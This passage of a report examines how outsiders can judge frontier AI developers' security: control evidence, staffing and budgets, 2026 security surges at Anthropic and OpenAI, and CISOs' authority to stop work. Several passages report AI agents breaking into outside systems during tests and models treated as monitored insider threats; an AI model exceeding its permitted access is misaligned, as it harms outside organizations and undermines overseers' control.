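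Fast patching, or the prompt installation of security updates, shows the opposite pattern. Only 24% of organizations aimed to fix high-severity flaws within seven days, and the rest had an incident rate 2.19 times as high. By the same arithmetic, about 5% of the fast patchers had an incident, compared with 11% of the rest. A "yes" has a likelihood ratio of about 2, and a "no" about 0.86. The report ranks hardening far above fast patching as a protection, but a reviewer learns more from a "yes" about patching than from a "yes" about hardening, because few organizations can truthfully say they patch fast.

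It is uncertain whether companies answer truthfully, because their answers affect the price of insurance and sometimes whether they can buy it at all. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* models how insurers should audit customers who can misstate their security to get a discount. The patching question is also about a target, not how long patches actually take. Marsh McLennan looked at each control in isolation, so part of any apparent benefit may come from other things that well-run companies do.

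Results for multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, varied with how organizations used it. Requiring it for all remote logins had a ratio of 1.25. Requiring it for administrators' accounts or for the most sensitive data had ratios of 0.85 and 0.84, meaning that organizations with these measures had slightly more incidents. Only organizations that answered "yes" to all three questions did clearly better, with a ratio of 1.44. Marsh McLennan concludes that the control works when a company applies it everywhere. That is plausible, but the analysts examined the combination because the single questions had given weak results, and this kind of search can find patterns that are due to chance.

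The ranking has also changed. In 2025 the company published an update, which Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) describes as covering thousands of organizations. Risk Academy's *Cyber incident response planning a key control in reducing cyber risk* lists the update's top four controls: software that detects attacks on individual machines, logging and monitoring, staff training with phishing tests, and planning for incidents. Hardening, by far the strongest control in 2023, is not among them, so a control's place in one ranking is weak evidence of its place in the next.

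On the fourth item, incident response planning, *Cyber incident response planning a key control in reducing cyber risk* (Musselwhite, 2025) reports that organizations that regularly rehearse their response were 13% less likely to have a material incident, which is a small difference. A plan for dealing with a break-in does not obviously prevent one, but rehearsals may expose weaknesses in time to fix them. Rehearsals may also simply be more common at organizations that take security seriously.

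### Do controls predict better than attitudes?

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies that linked security measures to real outcomes, eleven from industry and seven from universities. The two measures that most consistently ranked highest were reducing the number of systems and services an attacker can reach and patching quickly. Several of the strongest indicators are visible from outside the organization. In a study by the insurer Coalition, customers running software that its maker no longer supports had 3.69 times the odds of making a claim, and those with one unresolved critical flaw had a 33% higher likelihood of making one.

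The review found much less support for asking whether a company has a given control. Studies by Microsoft and Google reported that multifactor authentication stopped 99% of account compromises and 94% of attacks that began with phishing, yet it ranked last among the eleven controls in the review's data from Marsh McLennan. The companies were testing their own products, and results for individual accounts may not hold for whole organizations, but Woods and Seymour think the gap is also partly due to companies using the control inconsistently. They conclude that how an organization runs a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. Beard (2025) reports in *Marsh report urges focus on proper implementation of security controls* that Marsh McLennan made the same point about complete deployment and proper configuration in its update.

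In the review, 69% of ransomware victims with multifactor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multifactor authentication does not help a company restore its files, so using it was probably a sign that a company was better prepared in general.

There is little evidence on organizational structures. In an IBM study of 26 factors that might affect the cost of a breach, board oversight ranked 16th and appointing a CISO 18th, while having an incident response team ranked fifth. The rankings cover only the cost of breaches that occurred, so they cannot be used to judge whether any of these factors helps prevent one.

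Much of this research involves commercial interests. Woods and Seymour both list Coalition as an affiliation, and its study is among those they reviewed. They argue that the results are more credible because the findings favour routine maintenance over products a vendor could sell. This is a fair point about security products, but an insurer that scans its customers' networks also benefits from evidence that scans predict claims. The research is also biased towards what is easy to measure. Scans cover web and mail servers but not internal controls, so patching may rank high partly because researchers can see it.

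The evidence on whether specific, verifiable controls predict break-ins better than attitudes do is indirect. The nuclear researchers compared attitudes with plant performance, while Woods and Seymour included only studies of controls, procedures and technologies. Neither tested a culture survey and a set of controls against break-ins at the same companies. Still, the results consistently favour records of behaviour. A company's record, such as how quickly it patches or cleans up infected machines, predicts break-ins better than its statement that it has a control, and in the safety research, behaviour predicted accidents where opinions did not. Security culture, as defined at the start, consists partly of habits, so it can still be studied through evidence of those habits, such as the dates on which a company fixed known flaws. The results favour this approach over asking people how much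 they value security.

### What does not carry over to AI developers

There are too few frontier developers to repeat any of these studies. With 63 nuclear sites, a measured correlation of −0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.06 to −0.51. A study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations, described by Morrow and colleagues, found relationships in the expected direction, but none were statistically significant. With the twelve companies in METR's comparison of safety policies, a correlation would have to be about 0.58 to be significant, which is larger than any overall result in the nuclear study. Much of what researchers can predict elsewhere also comes from differences in size, which are of little use for comparing frontier developers. In one study of web-hosting companies, the numbers of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse,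 and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

Measurements go out of date sooner at organizations that grow quickly. Nuclear plants run the same equipment for decades, and a survey of a plant can still be accurate a year later. If an AI developer doubles its staff in the year after a survey, at least half of the people there at the end of that year were not there for the survey. New computing clusters and suppliers can make a network scan outdated just as quickly.

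The attackers differ too. Most of the incidents in these studies came from criminals or vandals, who can move on to an easier victim when a company patches quickly and exposes little. An intelligence service that wants one developer's weights cannot switch to another victim, but it can wait, recruit an employee or use a flaw for which no patch exists. Google's figures show that protection declines against a determined opponent. The same login check stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing but 76% of targeted attacks, which were not necessarily the work of states. Good hygiene remains necessary against a state, because poor hygiene would give it an easy way in, but the measured benefits probably overstate how much good hygiene helps.

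The largest gap concerns the theft of model weights, which could easily be missing from both public reports of break-ins and insurance claims. As Liu and colleagues explain, break-ins usually become public because an outsider notices them, as with a defaced website, or because the law requires a company to report the loss of customers' private information. Insurance claims usually follow a financial loss. Someone who quietly copies model weights may leave the website working, take no customer information, and cause no immediate loss for the developer to claim. If the theft is missing from the data, the developer would count as a success for whatever controls it happened to have.

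## Security staff and budget

Records of past incidents may miss the quiet theft of model weights, so a reviewer may look instead at what a developer puts into preventing it, measured by the number of people who work on security and the money the company spends on them. Both figures are harder to compare between companies than they seem, because they depend heavily on whom each company counts and what it divides the total by.

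### Who counts as security staff

Dedicated security staff are people whose whole job is security, such as those who investigate alerts, manage access to sensitive systems or attack the company's own defences to test them. Security-adjacent engineers do work that security depends on, but they also have other goals. Someone who maintains the login system may do more to protect the model weights than many people in the security department. Contractors may guard buildings, watch logs at night or carry out tests. A developer that rents computing power also relies on the cloud provider's guards, hardware engineers and security team, none of whom are on its payroll.

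Suppose a developer has 4,000 employees, 200 of whom (5%) are dedicated to security. If it also counts 160 engineers who look after logins, networks and reliability, the share rises to 9%, and including 40 contractors brings it to the equivalent of 10%. If the company then moves from rented data centres to its own and hires 100 guards, the dedicated share rises from 5% to about 7%, although the guards only replace ones the cloud provider used to employ.

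In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a published commitment on catastrophic risks, Anthropic forecast that roughly 5–10% of employees would have to work on security or security-adjacent tasks for the company to meet its "ASL-3 Security Standard", the protection it required for models above a certain level of danger. Anthropic did not promise to keep any ratio, and it could decide for itself which engineers were security-adjacent. The standard excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, so the range is not an estimate of the staff needed to stop an intelligence service. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, has no section on the ASL-3 Security Standard and relies more on regular risk reports, which the company aims to have independent outsiders review. The 5–10% figure is therefore best treated as an expectation from the earlier versions.

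Headcount becomes a weaker measure as software takes over the work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that AI now assesses almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person sees them. Fifty people with such a system may get through more alerts than 200 without it. Whether they catch more intruders depends on how often the software dismisses a real attack and on what people do with the alerts that reach them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a related task, automated monitors flagged flawed training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise), but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms.

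### What to divide the budget by

Surveys usually express security budgets as a share of revenue or of information technology (IT) spending. The *2025 Security Budget Benchmark Report*, by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search, put security at about 11% of IT spending on average. The previous year's edition put it at about 0.7% of revenue. These averages come mostly from companies whose IT consists of business software, office equipment and the people who run them. A frontier AI developer's main cost is compute, the processing power it uses to train and run models, which distorts comparisons with these averages.

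The table shows an invented developer over two years of fast growth.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $100m | $150m |
| Dedicated security staff as a share of employees (200 of 4,000, then 300 of 6,000) | 5% | 5% |
| Security spending as a share of revenue ($10bn, then $30bn) | 1% | 0.5% |
| As a share of ordinary IT spending ($500m, then $750m) | 20% | 20% |
| As a share of compute ($10bn, then $20bn) | 1% | 0.75% |
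| As a share of IT and compute together | 0.95% | 0.72% |

The developer raised its security spending by half. Relative spending held steady, fell by a quarter or fell by half, depending on the denominator. Security's share of the developer's IT spending is nearly twice the survey average of 11% if compute is excluded from IT spending, and less than a tenth of that average if compute is included.

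None of these denominators closely tracks what the developer has to protect. Revenue can triple because a product sells well, while a developer with no revenue may hold weights that a foreign government wants. Compute is a little closer, because each new cluster that holds a copy of the weights is another place to steal them from, but a cluster with twice as many chips does not need twice as many guards. Headcount bears on insider risk, since anyone with access can leak or be bribed, but security's share of headcount also rises if the company lays off its sales staff.

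The distortion is also large at real companies. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* mentions reports that Anthropic has agreed to a six-year, $45bn deal for computing capacity, or $7.5bn a year on average. Applying the 11% average to this contract alone would imply a security budget of $825m a year. That sum may be sensible, but an average drawn from ordinary companies is not evidence that it is.

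Some security costs do not appear in a security budget. When OpenAI's most capable models can use software tools during training and testing, the company monitors them to catch any that act outside their permitted limits. It estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models. This monitoring is a security cost insofar as a model can be an insider threat, but an accountant could reasonably enter it under research or computing.

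A company can announce a large sum for security that does not protect its own models. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* commits $1bn in subsidized access to its cybersecurity models over six months, mainly for organizations with few resources, such as water utilities, community banks and local governments. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reports that the company had funded 28 outside research projects from more than a thousand applications. Both programs may benefit the public, but neither indicates how hard it is to steal OpenAI's weights. Bug bounty payments are more relevant, because the company is paying to learn about flaws in its own systems.

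### How much a company would choose to spend

Even an accurate budget means little without some idea of what the right budget would be. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend if it considers only its own losses. Let L be the loss from a breach, v the probability of a breach if the company spends nothing more on security, and S(z,v) the probability after it spends an amount z. The company chooses z to maximize

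[v − S(z,v)]L − z

The first part is the expected loss that the spending prevents, and z is what it costs. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The company should therefore keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. For the two families of breach functions they studied, the best amount is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL.

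One of the simplest of these functions is S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how effective the spending is. Setting the benefit of the last dollar equal to its cost gives

vαL/(αz + 1)² = 1, so z = (√(vαL) − 1)/α

Suppose a developer with no further spending has a 50% chance (v) of having its weights stolen, the theft would cost it $1bn (L), and α is 0.02 per $1m. Then vαL is 10, and its square root is about 3.16. The developer should spend about $108m, which lowers the risk to 16%. That spending is about 22% of the original expected loss of $500m, well below the 37% ceiling.

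Now suppose the theft would cost society as a whole $10bn, perhaps because the thief used the model to attack hospitals and power companies. By the same formula, the developer should spend $450m, which would leave a risk of 5%. The additional $342m would prevent about $1.08bn in expected harm, but most of that benefit would go to people outside the company. A developer that spends only $108m may therefore be managing its own money sensibly while leaving everyone else badly protected.

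The company itself could also lose much less than $1bn, because it would still have its weights after a theft and may replace them with a newer model within months. In this example, a developer that expects to lose $100m or less should spend nothing more on security, however much harm a thief could do to others.

The model suggests that a security budget would be informative if it showed a developer knowingly spending beyond its own financial interest. Accepting that cost for the sake of security is close to the definition of security culture used here. But an outsider doesn't know v, α or L, so they cannot tell how much spending is in the company's financial interest.

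The company with the larger security budget can even be the less secure one. Suppose a second developer also stands to lose $1bn, but its spending is only a quarter as effective (α = 0.005) because its systems are old and complex or its attackers are more skilled. The formula gives it a budget of $116m, slightly more than the first developer's $108m, but its remaining risk is 32%, twice the first developer's.

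The 37% ceiling also does not hold in every case. Jan Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed a breach function for which the best amount to spend reaches 50% of the expected loss. It is also doubtful that security spending has diminishing returns when the attacker is an intelligence service. If such an attacker looks for whichever route remains open, closing nine of ten routes may achieve little, while closing the tenth may achieve a great deal. A company that considers only its own losses might then do best to spend either very little or an enormous amount.

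### Spending without changing the work

The Gordon-Loeb model assumes that money spent on security reduces risk. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Corey Angst and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption using data on more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 data breaches from 2005 to 2013. They expected the benefit to depend on why and how a hospital adopted its security measures. Substantive adopters build a measure into their daily routines, while symbolic adopters mostly respond to what regulators or peers expect.

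The researchers could not watch how each hospital worked, so they used a statistical model to divide the hospitals into two groups with different patterns of breaches over time. The hospitals they classified as symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older, for-profit, faith-based and non-academic, to belong to smaller health systems, and to be less adventurous with IT. Security investments were less effective in this group. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, using more security technology did not directly reduce breaches. The results support integrating security deeply into how an organization works, although the benefits took time to appear.

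The label "symbolic" is the weak point, because a small, old hospital may have bought its security tools in good faith and then lacked the staff to run them. Characteristics such as size and ownership cannot distinguish this from adoption for appearance. In either case, a reviewer who sees only the budget would overestimate the protection the money buys. The invented developer Alder, with its unread approvals, would be a symbolic adopter in this respect.

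The hospital traits do little to distinguish AI developers, because nearly all of these companies are young, rich and willing to try new technology. The delay matters more, because if security spending takes years to become part of people's routines, a sudden increase is weak evidence about a developer's security posture that year. This applies to what the two best-known developers did in 2026.

### The 2026 surges at Anthropic and OpenAI

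In early April 2026, Anthropic made hardening its defences a company-wide goal that took precedence over other work, including research where necessary. According to Anthropic, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, so not all of them worked on security itself. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

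The company reports that it cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It also reports that it set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder to send stolen weights out, and that it retired old infrastructure and expanded its monitoring of individual machines. These results are better evidence than the number of engineers because they are changes to actual defences and an independent auditor could check them.

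Sources describe OpenAI's surge differently. A Reuters report carried by NDTV, citing one unnamed person, says that a senior product executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's "production engineers" to security infrastructure in August 2026. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* says the company asked a quarter of its developers to set aside some time to find and fix weaknesses. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a sprint by more than 250 people from its security, research and applied teams, which took priority over everything except critical business operations. The three accounts may describe one effort or overlapping ones.

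Reassigning people supplies much more work than asking them to set aside some time. If 250 people work full-time, they supply about 62 person-years of work in three months but fewer than ten in two weeks. Anthropic's 150 engineers would have supplied about 38 person-years if they had worked full-time for three months. Neither company's account gives the hours worked, so a reviewer cannot compare the two surges by size.

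OpenAI gives more figures about its results. The sprint covered more than 100 service areas, and staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. AI agents wrote all the fixes, and the company later had to undo 0.53% of them. But OpenAI does not give the total number of flaws it found or the number still open, so a reviewer cannot tell what share of the problem those 53 issues were. Most usefully, OpenAI ran follow-up checks on whether the fixes that engineers had accepted into the code were actually running across its machines, and it reported that some were not. Counting only accepted fixes would have overstated its progress.

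### Commitment, earlier neglect, or both

There is a good case for reading the surges as commitment, but only if the company acts by choice. Pausing new features and taking researchers off model training delays the work that brings in customers and keeps a developer ahead of its rivals. Managers who care little about security would be more reluctant to accept that delay, so a voluntary surge meets Spence's condition for an informative signal. After a public embarrassment, however, a careless developer has almost as much reason as a careful one to move engineers to security.

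OpenAI's surge followed a July 2026 incident in which its AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Brockman acknowledges that the incident showed OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in real attacks. In the same month, according to NDTV, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the company's main code repository.

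Anthropic says its own effort began in April, before it disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. ITPro reported the 150 engineers as part of the response to those incidents. If the April date is right, a reviewer who relied on that account would give Anthropic too little credit. But Anthropic published the date and the list of results on 31 August, when it had an obvious interest in showing that it had acted early. Records of transfers and of changes to its systems could show when the effort began, but outsiders do not have them.

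Some of the evidence of earlier neglect comes from the work itself. Limiting access to what each job requires is standard advice, and if Anthropic could remove a good deal of unnecessary access in a few months, it could probably have removed some of it earlier. Anthropic says the threat had changed: its new model, Mythos, was a more attractive target, its staff were using many more autonomous agents, and its exposure was growing faster than its defences. This is plausible, but it also means that the defences had fallen behind.

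The evidence of neglect is stronger at OpenAI, although it comes largely from unnamed people. Five of them told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, and three said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and now conducts such reviews.

Both readings can be true, because a company can neglect its defences for years and then make a serious effort to repair them. A surge is therefore stronger evidence that a developer's security is improving than that it is good.

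A surge also protects only what its planners thought to include. Anthropic admits that its effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where the July incidents happened. In late October, months after most teams had met their exit criteria, a startup called Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached internal discussions of sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data accessed included business contact details and basic account records.

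The period after the engineers return to their old jobs may be more informative than the surge itself. The gains may last if the permanent team has grown or the new defaults need little upkeep. Otherwise, staff may return to old shortcuts at the next deadline. OpenAI has since announced that it is planning its "next internal security sprint". Regular sprints could be a healthy routine or a sign that the permanent team cannot keep up.

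### Which security staff a company keeps

Staff and budget totals can also hide a change in the kind of protection a company has. In 2025, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed members of its insider-risk team, whose job is to stop people with legitimate access from leaking or stealing secrets such as model weights. According to Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, the company confirmed the changes and said it needed to adapt to a wider set of threats as it grew. Zafar does not say how many people left or whether OpenAI replaced them.

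Suppose a developer dismisses five of the nine people on its insider-risk team and hires ten network engineers. A reviewer who tracks only total security headcount would record progress, because the total rises by five. The developer's defences against outside hackers may well improve, but the team that guards against disloyal employees is now less than half its former size.

The dismissals may mean that OpenAI changed how it guards against insiders, without reducing its effort or weakening its protection. A company can replace investigators with stricter access rules, which prevent some leaks that investigators would only discover later. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (July 2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff, both of which are aimed at insiders.

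It is hard to judge from a security incident whether a company has enough security staff. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI found the device, and its spokesperson said the company's recent actions showed that its security programme was working. A critic could reply that a working programme would have stopped the engineer sooner. Outsiders cannot tell whether a larger insider-risk team would have done so.

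A breakdown of staff by task would be more useful to a reviewer than the total, because some tasks need a minimum number of people. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 1,700 of them, so keeping one person on watch around the clock takes at least five employees. In the invented example, the four remaining members of the insider-risk team could not do this, even at a developer with hundreds of other security staff.

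## The security chief's reporting line and power to stop work

People who watch the logs around the clock can protect model weights only if somebody will act on what they find, even when that delays a launch. Reviewers often judge whether this will happen by how senior the CISO is. Seniority can mean four separate things:

- the reporting line: who sets the CISO's budget, pay and priorities and can dismiss them;
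- access to the board: whether the CISO can take a problem to the directors without an executive editing the message first;
- a written right to block: a rule that lets a named person or committee halt a launch or a training run on security grounds;
- a record of use: occasions when someone did halt work, and what that cost.

A company can have any of these without the others. The CISO at Alder, the invented firm with the unofficial model copy, could report to the chief executive, brief the board every quarter and have a written right to refuse any transfer of weights, and still leave the copy where it is. At another company, a CISO three levels below the chief executive might stop a training run with a phone call because the head of research trusts them.

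### Independence or influence

The usual objection to placing a CISO under the head of technology or product is that this executive has a conflict of interest. Suppose a launch carries a 2% risk of a theft that would cost the company $1bn, and delaying the launch to fix the weakness would cost $10m. The expected loss from theft is $20m, so the company should wait. But the head of product answers for the whole delay and would share the blame for a theft with several colleagues. If they count only a quarter of the loss, they weigh a $5m risk against a $10m delay and launch. A CISO who reports to the head of product has to persuade the person who writes their performance review, or go over that person's head. The head of product can also soften bad news before it reaches the chief executive and the board.

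A counterargument is that a CISO outside engineering loses influence over the work. Engineers make most of the choices that matter to security, such as which machines may reach the internet, long before anyone asks for approval. A CISO who is grouped with the lawyers and auditors may not hear of a training run until the computing time is booked. Suppose ten launches in a year have serious flaws. If a CISO inside engineering hears of all ten in time and wins the argument over five, the company fixes more flaws than it would with an independent CISO who wins every argument but hears of only three launches in time.

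Both arguments are plausible, and the size of each effect probably varies with the people involved, so a reviewer learns little from the reporting line alone. It would help more to know whether the CISO regularly meets the directors without the CISO's boss present, because such meetings ease the conflict of interest without moving the CISO away from the engineers.

### Studies of executives and boards

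The academic evidence is indirect, because the best-known studies cover IT executives, chief executives and board committees rather than CISOs. Using data from 2003 to 2008, Kwon, Rees Ulmer and Wang found that companies with an IT executive in the top management team were less likely to have a breach (*The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches*, 2013).

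For an early version of the work, the poster *Information Risk Management and IT Executives’ Structural Status*, Kwon, Rees and Wang searched news services and found 577 incidents, 232 of them at public companies. In their statistical model, having an IT executive in the top team had a coefficient of −0.366 for breaches, with 0.215 in brackets, presumably the standard error. If the model is logistic, as is usual for a yes-or-no outcome, this multiplies the odds of a breach by e^−0.366, or about 0.69. A 10% chance of a breach would then become about 7%.

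This estimate is imprecise. Its 95% range is about 0.46 to 1.06, which includes no effect, and it is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that such executives are associated with *more* breaches. The poster shows a stronger relationship with weaknesses in companies' IT controls, where the coefficient of −0.725 corresponds to roughly half the odds. That result may be more useful because the information about controls came from external auditors and did not depend on a company noticing an intruder and the press reporting it.

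In a talk on the project, Kwon also reported that large pay differences within the top team were associated with more breaches, but turnover among IT executives was not significantly associated with breaches. The turnover result is some reason for a reviewer not to read too much into one security chief's departure, although a CISO is not the same as an IT executive.

Even if taken at face value, the main finding does not support moving the CISO's reporting line away from technology. The IT executive in these data is often the chief information officer (CIO), who runs a company's internal IT and is the person critics say a CISO should not report to. The finding fits at least as well with the view that security improves when someone who understands the systems is among a company's top executives.

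Practitioners also quote a PwC survey on CISOs who report to the CIO. Such a survey is weak evidence about the effect of a reporting line because companies self-report both their structure and their losses. Companies whose CISO reports to the CIO may also differ from others in size or industry.

Board committees on technology are less common than IT executives. *What is the role of the board‐level technology committee?* (Harrast and Swaney, 2019) puts the share of public companies with one at about 10%. Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016) propose in *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* that companies can use such a committee to signal that they can detect and respond to breaches, and they found that share prices suffered less from external breaches at companies with a committee. Investors were apparently reassured, but they see much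 the same signs as any other outsider, so their confidence is not evidence that the committee improves security. By Spence's condition the committee is a poor signal, because a careless company can set one up as easily as a careful one.

In *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, Haislip, Lim and Pinsker studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US-listed firms, from 2005 to 2013. Companies with a technology committee, or with a chief executive who had IT expertise, were more likely to report a breach, while companies whose chief financial officer had IT expertise were less likely to. Haislip and colleagues interpret the higher rates as better detection and the lower rates as better prevention. Either explanation could be right, but choosing between them after seeing the data makes it possible to interpret any result as favorable.

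A later paper by the same researchers, *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, extends the study period to 2017. This time, IT expertise in chief executives was associated with fewer breaches. Because the association changed direction between the two studies, a reviewer cannot rely on it.

### Companies that reorganize after a breach

A breach can also lead a company to change its governance. The American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance* summarizes a study of audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts and often its risks. Companies that had suffered breaches were more likely to write IT oversight into their audit committee's charter.

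An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Last year, 100 of 1,000 companies had a breach. Forty of those 100 respond by creating a technology committee, and 45 of the other 900 also create one. Without a committee, a company that had a breach last year has a 20% chance of another this year, and any other company has a 4% chance of a breach. A committee cuts each risk by a quarter, to 15% and 3%.

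In the example, the 85 companies with a committee will have about seven breaches this year (8.6%), and the 915 without one will have about 46 (5%). The committees reduce breaches, but companies that have them are breached more often because 40% of the companies that had a breach last year created a committee, compared with only 5% of the others. The problem remains even if a researcher counts only the breaches that came after the committee, as the example does. A researcher has to compare companies with similar histories. Among companies that had a breach last year, the rate is 15% with a committee and 20% without one.

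The same caution applies when an AI developer announces a new committee or gives its CISO a new title. If the announcement follows an incident, the incident may be better evidence of the developer's security at that moment than the new structure is.

### What the developers disclose

Item 106 of Regulation S-K, a Securities and Exchange Commission rule, requires US-listed companies to describe in their annual reports how the board oversees cybersecurity risk and which committee, if any, is responsible. They must also describe management's role, including which managers handle the risk, what expertise they have and whether they report to the board about it. The rule does not require a company to state whom the CISO answers to or whether the CISO can halt a launch. It covers Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, but not private companies such as OpenAI. Each of the three listed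 companies reports on its whole group, and good oversight of an advertising or office-software business does not establish that anyone can stop a training run in the group's AI laboratory.

Anthropic filed a prospectus for a stock market listing in October 2026. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, describes a two-member safety and risk committee of the board, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee gives security a possible route to the directors, but its existence does not show how often the CISO uses it. A prospectus does not have to include the Item 106 disclosures, so Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company should be more informative on this point.

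The filing covers threats in much more detail. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warns of attacks by nation-states, of job applicants with false identities, and of outsiders pressuring employees to share secrets. Such filings normally include long lists of risks, which show what a company's lawyers have thought of but not who has the authority to respond.

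How useful it is for a security chief to have access to the board depends partly on how independent the directors are. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic says the Trust's appointees became a majority of the seven directors when Narasimhan joined. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having a fully independent nominating committee, and the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

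Amodei is also responsible for the company's core operations. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reports that the chief technology officer, Rahul Patil, who runs all of engineering, answers to her, and that Vitaly Gudanets joined from Netflix as CISO. This doesn't establish whom Gudanets answers to. If he answers to Patil, the conflict-of-interest argument applies directly. If he answers to Amodei, he can appeal to her as Patil's equal. The blog thezvi, in a close reading of the prospectus, argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. On that view, the directors offer a CISO less support against the founders than the Trust's majority suggests.

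Anthropic's written policy gives the power to stop work to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, these two make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. The policy's governance section gives the chief information security officer no role. The chief executive and the RSO also made the final decisions under an earlier version, as noted by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety.

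The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the two officers have made it. They must approve it only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks. The policy also promises that Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

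Giving the decision to the chief executive means nobody below can quietly overrule it, but the chief executive also answers for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. The RSO could act as a check, but neither the approval procedure nor the governance section has a rule for what happens if the two disagree. The RSO has real stop authority only if their refusal is enough to stop a launch, and is otherwise an adviser.

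The other large developers' policies state when work should stop more clearly than who would stop it. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found conditions for halting both deployment and development in the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and in the Anthropic policy then in force. The xAI policy had conditions only for halting deployment. The difference matters for theft because a thief can copy a trained model before its release. Meta's policy has some of the firmest wording. In it, the company promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. But somebody has to decide that the model has reached the threshold, and a company can avoid stopping by never deciding that it has.

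The best public account of who makes security decisions at OpenAI is a New York Times investigation, republished by DT Next. Employees said that the president, Greg Brockman, and the CISO, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. The employees spoke anonymously, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article does not quote the company's spokesperson disputing this description.

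If the account is right, Stuckey has the senior access that the argument for influence recommends, because he works directly with one of the two most senior people in the company. He may have much less independence. As president, Brockman is presumably also responsible for releasing products on time, and the same investigation reports that executives continued tests to keep to the release schedule after two employees had warned them about weak monitoring. A CISO who makes decisions jointly with such an executive may be unable to prevail when they disagree, and outsiders would see only the final decision.

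### What a record of stopping work can show

The strongest evidence that security staff can stop work is that they have done so. Suppose a developer has 20 launches and large training runs in a year, each with a 10% chance of a security problem serious enough to justify a delay. If security staff can always stop such work, the chance of a year with no stops is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they succeed only a quarter of the time, the chance is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%. A year without stops is about five times as likely in the second case, so it is fairly strong evidence of weak authority.

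The sign loses its value if the developer whose security chief has real authority also has fewer problems. If only 2% of its launches justify a delay, its chance of a year without stops is 67%, slightly higher than at the weak developer. Outsiders also hear only about stops that a company announces or a journalist uncovers. A reviewer with access to internal records should therefore ask about small, routine cases, such as a rejected request to move weights to another cluster, because these are more common than halted launches and aren't staged for the public.

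### OpenAI's pause of work on Astra

OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 are an unusually public example of stopping work over security. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a then-unreleased model, and had therefore paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. This was one of several overlapping pauses that began after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) together give the sequence. In the table, reinforcement learning is training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

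| What OpenAI stopped | When | How work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of its most capable models in research clusters, where they could run code or reach the internet | Immediately after the July incident | Case by case, through a more restricted system |
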